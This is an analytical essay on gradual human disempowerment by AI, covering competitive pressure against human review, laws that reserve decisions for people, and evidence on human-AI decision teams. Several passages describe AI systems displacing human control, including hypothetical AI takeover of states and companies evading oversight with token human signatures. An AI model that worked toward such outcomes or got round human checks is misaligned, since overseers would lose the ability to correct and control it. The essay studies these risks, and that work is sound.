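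Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests at all, a question the earlier accounts mostly skip. One reason they give is that people steer these institutions on purpose, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that the institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. Companies therefore have to attract both customers and workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without force. People easily overlook how much this need protects them, because nobody has ever lived in a large society without it.

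AI could remove the need for people. If it does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies no longer depends on its citizens being productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or other outside income and tend to answer less to their citizens. An automated army would also be less likely than a human one to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

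A loss in one area can then cause losses in the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone a generous income. That deals with poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. The AI companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and winning over the public. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to protect people's economic position makes them rely on it more just as its reasons to serve them are weakening.

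People could lose influence without anyone abolishing elections. Ministers could still pass laws, with AI advising them which ones to pass, writing the text and explaining existing law. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

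The process might also be hard to notice in time. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise while AI automates part of the economy, then collapse before it has automated everything. This could happen even if each AI system always did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

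### What a human step costs

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a "significant competitive disadvantage". Some simple arithmetic shows how large the disadvantage could be. Let *h* be the share of total decision time that stays human, and suppose AI makes the rest nearly instant. The decision still takes *h* of the original time, so:

maximum speed-up = 1/*h*

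Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

Suppose a company takes 100 hours to decide on a new product, including 5 hours for a director to review the plan. If AI reduces the other 95 hours to almost nothing, the decision takes about 5 hours, which is 20 times faster. If the director also cuts the review to one hour, the decision is 100 times faster. Better AI can't speed it up further, because the company is waiting for the director. A rival with no human step doesn't have this limit. If its AI needs six minutes per decision, it can make 50 decisions in the time the first company takes to make one with a five-hour review.

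This gap matters only if decisions are what slow the companies down. Suppose a launch takes 100 days: 60 days of building and physical testing, 35 days of decisions that AI can make instantly, and 5 days of human review. If both companies use AI for those decisions, the one that keeps its review launches in 65 days and its rival in 60, a difference of about 8%. Human approval would slow drug trials, harvests and bridge building by a much smaller percentage than share trading or defence against a cyberattack. If robots learn to build and test faster, though, the same five days will slow the company by a larger percentage.

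A reserved decision also slows a company little if it is rare. Suppose a company makes 1,000 routine decisions that take an hour each and one reserved decision that takes its board 5 hours. The board's share is 5 hours out of 1,005, or about 0.5%, so handing the routine decisions to AI could speed up the whole process by at most about 200 times. That limit assumes the AI waits while the board decides. If it can continue with the routine decisions in the meantime, the delay is smaller.

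People can also make their decisions in advance. For example, a hospital that has already decided how much weight to give urgency and years of life loses no time when AI allocates a liver in seconds. This works as long as new cases resemble the ones people had in mind. Wars and financial panics tend to include cases that don't, and then people have to either take time to decide or let the AI extend the rule.

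A permanent disadvantage doesn't always mean elimination. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it leaves more decisions to people. After a century, the first economy would be about two and a half times as large as the second. The second country would have less power in the world, but it would be more than 5,000 times richer than when it started. The main danger to it would be that the larger country might use force, which is why military competition is a harder case than trade.

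Some decisions face almost no direct competition. A defendant can't take a criminal case to a faster court, and hospitals in most countries don't compete for donor livers. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that whole states compete, so a country with slow courts and expensive hospitals might still face pressure to automate them. That pressure is much weaker than the pressure on a trading firm that loses money every second it delays.

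### Mowshowitz's exception

Mowshowitz draws the bleakest conclusion from this argument. He thinks every alternative to handover is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

The argument is that if superintelligence existed and people still had the final say, any company or country could gain an advantage by dropping its human decision-makers, so somebody would have to stop them all. If one group of people has the power to do that, the result resembles Kaczynski's elite. If AI has it, people have already given up the most important power. If rivals promise one another to keep people involved, each has a reason to break the promise first. Boaz Barak's plan to have AI monitor other AI has the same enforcement problem.

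Mowshowitz also quotes people inside the industry who feel unable to resist the pressure. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says organisations end up speeding AI along and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal. Teslo said some AI developers in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own. These remarks show how the pressure feels inside a few companies, but they are weaker evidence about what governments could do. The developers' wish for an outside force suggests that some would welcome a binding rule.

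Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to pursue Mowshowitz's exception. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect humans to go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but think a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent this.

But a ban on superintelligence would have to bind every rival too, so it isn't obviously more stable than a rule that reserves decisions for people. A ban would be easier to check, because inspectors can look for the enormous data centres that training requires but can't easily see whether an official has really thought about a decision. People would also enforce a ban while they still held most of the power, whereas they would have to enforce reserved decisions for as long as superintelligence existed. On the other hand, a ban gives up far more of AI's benefits, which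 makes cheating more tempting. Mowshowitz may be right that a ban is the best option, but he is judging from the plans he has seen so far, and someone may yet think of a better plan.

### Agreements, owners and advisers

If every company had to keep the same 5% of decision time human, all of them would face the same 20-fold cap and none would fall behind by obeying. This is Critch's advice about the restaurant. It should work best within one country, where a single government can bind every bank or hospital, and is harder between countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value people give up by following a rule, the more reason they have to evade it. In the product example, a company that secretly took its director out of its decisions would decide 50 times faster than its honest rivals, and it could hide this by having the director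 sign everything. Still, states have kept some agreements on nuclear and other weapons despite strong reasons to cheat, so competition doesn't make restraint impossible.

Shareholders are a more hopeful comparison. They don't choose a large company's suppliers or design its products, and most of them couldn't. But they elect the board, receive the profits and can vote to sell the business. These decisions are few and slow, so they barely delay the company's work. People might own AI-run companies, or govern AI-run ministries, in much the same way.

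The comparison with shareholders depends on people having similar protections. Shareholders rely on auditors who understand the accounts, courts that will enforce a vote and other managers they could hire instead. The boards in the production web have every formal power a board has today, but they can't tell what their companies are doing. And nobody could easily replace the 100 billion AI workers in Christiano's example.

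Humans' share of ownership can shrink as well. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose humans own half of the world's capital and AIs, with a legal right to property, own the rest. Both halves earn 10% a year, but humans spend 3% of their capital each year while the AIs reinvest everything. After 50 years the humans are about 29 times richer but own only a fifth of the total. A law against AIs owning assets, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the possible remedies, would prevent this particular decline because all the capital would still belong to humans, though perhaps to very few of them.

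AI could also make human oversight faster. If an AI adviser helps the director understand in one hour what used to take five, the maximum speed-up rises from 20 times to 100 times, and she still makes the decision. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest AI delegates that defend people's interests at machine speed. But a delegate that negotiates for her is making some of her decisions, and she may need another AI to check whether it represents her faithfully.

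People disagree about how far good advisers would help. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that a halfway situation wouldn't last. People with fairly well aligned AI would use it at once to build better aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the ability to do this would go on to lose nearly everything. He could also imagine a patchwork in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control, and both kinds of state survive.

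Kulveit and colleagues think that obedient AI isn't enough to stop competition from pushing people out. Suppose two companies have honest AI advisers, and each adviser correctly reports that its company would beat the other by dropping human review. Both AIs are serving their owners well, but the race continues. Shulman's optimism therefore depends on advisers that can also help rivals strike bargains and check that everyone keeps them. This is a different skill from doing what one owner wants, though AIs may turn out to be unusually good at it.

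### Weak institutions and popular resistance

Another objection is that institutions often served people badly long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with human interests, and acknowledge that states have seized property and committed genocide while depending on human labour. Slaveholders depended almost completely on enslaved people and still treated them terribly. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly don't work, but pensioners vote, and most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. Needing people's work is evidently neither sufficient nor always necessary for treating them well.

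Norway is a useful test of the comparison with oil states. It was already an established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gains a huge income that doesn't come from its workers. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to staff its hospitals, schools and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody. There is also reason to expect AI to erode a country's institutions faster if they are already weak.

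Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone organises against it, which would be odd given how often people have fought over new technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. He also points out that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He therefore thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such machine exists.

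He is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition, especially when most Americans tell pollsters they want humans in charge. But his point about beliefs can also support the forecast. If every company expects its rivals to drop their human decision-makers, each has a reason to do it first, and the prediction comes true. Opposition also has to come early enough. Strikes are powerful only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they begin.

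### How experts rate the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The five risks the experts rated most severe included competitive dynamics but not loss of human agency. The other four were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

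The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. Examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. With practical, affordable safeguards, the figure fell to 7%, so the experts apparently don't regard competitive pressure as unstoppable. But even with those safeguards, they gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of human agency, at least a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe.

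The study only partly tests the instability claim. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, in which case a five-year forecast would miss most of it. In the study, "competitive dynamics" means developers and states rushing out unsafe systems, which could happen while people still made every major decision. Concentration of power may be closer to what Kaczynski feared, and the experts gave it an 11% chance of leading to catastrophe even with safeguards.

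### What would settle it

Both sides make predictions that people could check, at least in part, before it is too late to act on the answer.

| What to watch | If competition pushes people out | If reserved decisions can last |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies, only some of which keep a human step | Those that keep it lose customers or give it up | They hold their market share, or customers pay extra for it |
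| Countries with different rules on AI | Strict countries relax their rules after companies leave | Looser countries tighten theirs, or an agreement holds |
| Governments that live increasingly on taxes from AI | They respond less to what voters want | Elections change policy as much as before |
| People who use AI advisers | They spend less time on each decision and rarely change the result | They understand more and still sometimes change the result |
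| A delegated decision that goes badly | Nobody can afford to take it back | People take it back and bear the cost |

Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP, how much money AI spends unsupervised, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but a company could let AI make 99% of its decisions and still have people make the few most important ones. Rising wages would offer little reassurance, because the model in *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that wages will rise at first.

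The most revealing of these tests is probably whether people can take a decision back from AI. A government could find out without waiting for a disaster by returning one automated service to human staff for a month every year and publishing the cost. If the cost kept rising until no minister dared to repeat the exercise, Christiano's warning would be coming true.

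## Decisions that law already reserves for people

Law already reserves some decisions for people, which provides evidence on whether such rules can be defined and enforced. A rule has to identify the decision, specify who must make it and what that person must do, and deter people from letting a machine decide instead. Existing rules cover decisions as different as launching a nuclear weapon and refusing a loan. Most specify who must act much more clearly than how much thought that person must give the decision.

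### Nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement doesn't name the person who must decide or explain what control involves, and it sets up no inspections or penalties. It also covers only the decision itself, so AI could still detect an incoming missile, judge whether it was real and recommend a response.

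A month later, Congress wrote a more specific rule into American law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. A system that launched unless somebody stopped it in time would break the rule, so the statute excludes level 6 and above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Section 1638 lists no exceptions, but it is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

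The statute also does not specify how much the human's judgement has to matter. If a president ordered officers to retaliate whenever a detection system reported an attack, as in one of Critch's stories, people would still turn the keys, but the system would in effect have decided to retaliate.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote wasn't obviously a rejection of the principle, because in 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers more than the Lima statement, because it also applies to AI that informs the decision, such as a system that assesses whether an attack is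 real.

### Autonomous weapons

With other weapons, states disagree about which part of an attack a person has to decide. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each target, so a commander could choose the place, time and kind of target, and then release a weapon that finds targets by itself.

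Senior officials have to review most weapons of this kind before development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend a ship or base against sudden attack and don't target people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The department can discipline staff who ignore the directive, but it can also rewrite the directive at any time, and nobody outside the department has a right to enforce it.

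Critics of such weapons usually demand *meaningful human control* instead. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year the phrase was central to UN talks, but it still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and the person must own that process.

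Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend an hour destroying tanks in a valley, and a school bus drives in beside them. If the drone attacks anyway and nobody can call it off, the first condition fails, because a strong reason to stop has had no effect. If the commander never understood how the drone picks its targets, the second fails, because the commander can't fairly treat the attack as their own. A commander's signature on the mission order wouldn't meet either condition, because both are about effective control.

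Another definition that Liu and Xu cite is easier to test. It requires that people have enough time to make informed choices and that those choices change what the system does. An investigator could find out what an operator saw, how many seconds they had and whether the weapon would have responded to their commands.

Since 2024 a UN group of governmental experts (GGE) has worked on rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit their targets, where and how long they operate, and the number of attacks. People should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human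 intervention.

None of this requires a person to choose each target. The same draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening, so requiring a person at that point would amount to banning autonomous use. The draft reserves for people the decisions around the attack, such as where to send the weapon and for how long. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise judgement and control before the weapon selects its target.

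Campaigners thought the draft too weak. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft told states to ensure human control without clearly banning weapons that lack it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two further limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wants the second limit because other targets can change status. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers for a while and return to ordinary service before the weapon strikes it.

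By the last week of talks, these groups were mostly defending what was already in the draft. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission, and to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. The phrase "control and human judgment" does not specify that the control must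 be human, and Türkiye's delegate said in another United Nations transcript that the references to it created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control.

On 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, although seven countries had proposed to start negotiating a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a stricter text. After more than a decade of talks, no treaty reserves the choice of a target for a human. States agree much more easily on who is responsible for an attack. The GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which establishes formal responsibility but leaves effective control to be settled later.

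### The right to a human decision in Europe

Civil law is better evidence, because people can take a company to court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruiting.

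Article 22 makes exceptions if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. For many decisions, Article 22 therefore guarantees a human only to people who ask for one afterwards. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

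The weak point is the word "solely", because a bank could try to get around the rule by hiring someone to click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But companies can also split a decision, so that one firm's software makes the judgment and another firm's staff formally decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on that arrangement in 2023.

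### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who have similar characteristics and sends a score to lenders. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

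SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

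The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If SCHUFA was correct that it hadn't decided anything, OQ couldn't use this right. SCHUFA knew the logic but wouldn't have to disclose it, and the lender that made the decision generally wouldn't know it.

The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), works through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
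2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so the court treated this condition as met.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score affected the person significantly, at the very least.

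The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also reasoned that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and people in OQ's position would lose their protection.

In terms of the four questions from the liver case, the bank had the authority to decide, but the score determined the result. The court attached legal duties to the judgement even though the bank formally made the decision. A regulator would need to do the same with a company that secretly takes its director out of its decisions but has the director sign everything.

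The ruling didn't ban credit scores. The court said that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA's scoring needed one of the three exceptions. German law has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was enough, partly because it regulates how a score is used and not how it is produced. The ruling did not get OQ a loan. The CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

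A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision only because of how banks use it, so the judgment depends heavily on one finding of fact. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first refuses 980 of them. The second bank also considers their savings and income, and refuses 600. The score is probably a decision at the first bank and might be only evidence at the second. The court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score, and SCHUFA can't fully control how its customers use its scores.

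A high refusal rate doesn't prove deference either, since the score may be good at identifying people who won't repay. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what the loan officers would have decided without the score.

It is also unclear how far the court's reasoning extends. The court stressed that the case involved three parties, with the knowledge in one company and the formal decision in another. A hospital that ran its own software to allocate livers would have the knowledge and also make the decision. Its case would depend on whether a physician who confirms forty recommendations a day is involved enough that the decisions are not "solely" automated. The guidelines suggest that the physician is not, though the hospital could argue that its physicians were free to disagree.

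In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right that OQ had tried to use. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

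Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Member state governments seem to have resisted. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions came next. The current Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new text.

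### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the machine and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or help judges apply the law. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

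Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene. An overseer who could reverse any output but never does may comply if the system and the training were adequate. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

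The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but companies and governments weren't ready. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which went forward for adoption in June, delays them until 2 December 2027 for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The most detailed general rule on human oversight has therefore not yet been tested in practice.

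### Doctors and judges

Some laws reserve a decision for a particular profession. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The state can fine an insurer that breaks the rule, and a wilful breach can be a crime.

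Software may still approve treatment on its own. The law requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient, which avoids much of the delay that reserved decisions can cause. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software approves 8,500, clinicians need to review only the other 1,500. Because the rule binds competing insurers equally, their main remaining temptation is to rush clinicians through those 1,500. The law lists the factors clinicians must consider but sets no minimum review time and no test of whether they considered those factors.

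Article 15 of Italy's 2025 law on AI sets a similar rule for courts. When a court uses AI, the judge must still make every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. A judge who let software decide which witness to believe would break this rule, even if the judge then chose the sentence alone. AI may help with research and administration, but the article makes no exception for simple cases.

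It contains no penalty of its own either, so a litigant would have to rely on an ordinary appeal or a disciplinary complaint. Proving a breach would be hard unless the judge left obvious traces, such as citations to cases that don't exist. A judge who adopted a sound AI draft without much thought would probably never be caught. The litigant might have no complaint about the outcome, and the law doesn't settle the moral question of whether they would still have lost something.

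### When the machine gets the job

Some governments have instead relaxed rules that reserve decisions for people. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The AI questions the patient, checks for problems and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and leaves out riskier ones such as opioids. Renewing a prescription would normally require a licensed professional, but Utah permitted the trial under a scheme that lets it relax its own rules for companies testing AI.

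The state removed the human in steps. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI could issue them alone and pass doubtful cases to a doctor. This resembles, on a tiny scale, the testing that Bentham's Bulldog wants before a handover. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare dangers. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

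The AI has no legal personality, so a harmed patient would have to sue the company, Doctronic, which took out malpractice insurance to cover the AI's work. The patient might be as likely to get compensation as after a doctor's mistake. But no individual would have made the decision, and no medical board could take away the AI's licence, though Utah could end the trial.

Albania gave an AI a much grander title but perhaps less power. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's website, as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. The presidential decree for the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and running the AI minister, so he is legally accountable for it.

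Diella is almost the reverse of the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, because here the AI holds the office while a politician holds the legal authority. Diella's title doesn't show whose judgement determines who wins a contract. Officials might write the criteria, choose the data and correct the results, in which case Diella is procurement software presented as an official. Or they might accept its rankings every time. A company that lost a tender would need to know which of these happened, and could reasonably ask for the kind of explanation that OQ wanted from SCHUFA.

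### What a signature proves

Most of these rules require a person to act, or at least to be able to act. A person could comply with some of them, but not others, by accepting everything the AI recommends.

| Rule | What a person must do | Could they accept every recommendation and still comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear statute | Take a positive action to carry out the President's decision | Yes |
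| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Perhaps; the directive sets no fixed minimum |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Not if a court or regulator finds that the software in effect decided |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Oversee the system, with the power to overrule it | Probably, if they were able to overrule it |
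| California's insurance law | Consider the patient's case and decide whether care is necessary | Only if they considered each case first |
| Italy's rule on judges | Decide the law, the facts and the ruling | Only if they reached each conclusion themselves |

Lawmakers can evidently define a decision reserved for people. California's law does so precisely enough that an insurer can't easily claim to have misunderstood it, partly because denying a claim is a familiar event. The nuclear and weapons texts are vague mostly because states have to consent to their own limits, and less because nobody could write a better definition.

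Enforcing the human's part is harder. An inspector can easily check the record left by a signature or a turned key, but judgement leaves much less evidence. California and Italy require judgement, but their laws give inspectors little to measure it by. Article 22 goes furthest, since the guidelines discount token reviewers and the court in SCHUFA used the pattern of results to find out what had really determined the outcome. Even so, a bank that nearly always follows a score may be deferring to it or agreeing with it. The best evidence would be a record of what the loan officer, clinician or judge concluded before seeing the machine's answer, but none of these laws requires one.

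## What people add when they review AI decisions

Researchers can collect the record that these laws don't require. They ask a doctor for a diagnosis, show her the AI's answer, let her change her mind, and compare both of her answers with the truth. These experiments can show whether human review improves the results and whether the reviewer's own judgement still affects them. A judge who overrules an algorithm on a whim has effective control but makes the decisions worse, while a doctor who accepts everything from an excellent AI gets good results but decides very little.

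### People alone, AI alone and both together

Most studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows whether AI helps people. They don't also test the AI by itself, so they can't show whether people help the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results.

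The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If one group averages 75, another averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

On average, people with AI did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

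That average combines two opposite results: people and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team cited by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

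Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. The experiments didn't test this directly, but it would explain why review helps when AI is weaker than the reviewer and hurts when it is stronger. Performance losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the findings apply fairly directly to systems in which AI proposes and a person approves.

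Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI by itself, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the −0.35 figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Still, it gives no sign that better AI has made human review more useful. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though other differences between the experiments might explain that.

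### Judges who overrule an algorithm

People in experiments usually have little at stake, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the recommendation and could ignore it for any reason. The 62 judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases, including more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

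A judge who releases 90% of defendants will probably see more of them arrested again than one who releases 70%, even if both predict equally well. To make the comparison fair, Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83 whom the algorithm rated safest.

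Nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin to decide when to override.

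The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

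The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would need far better records than most courts have.
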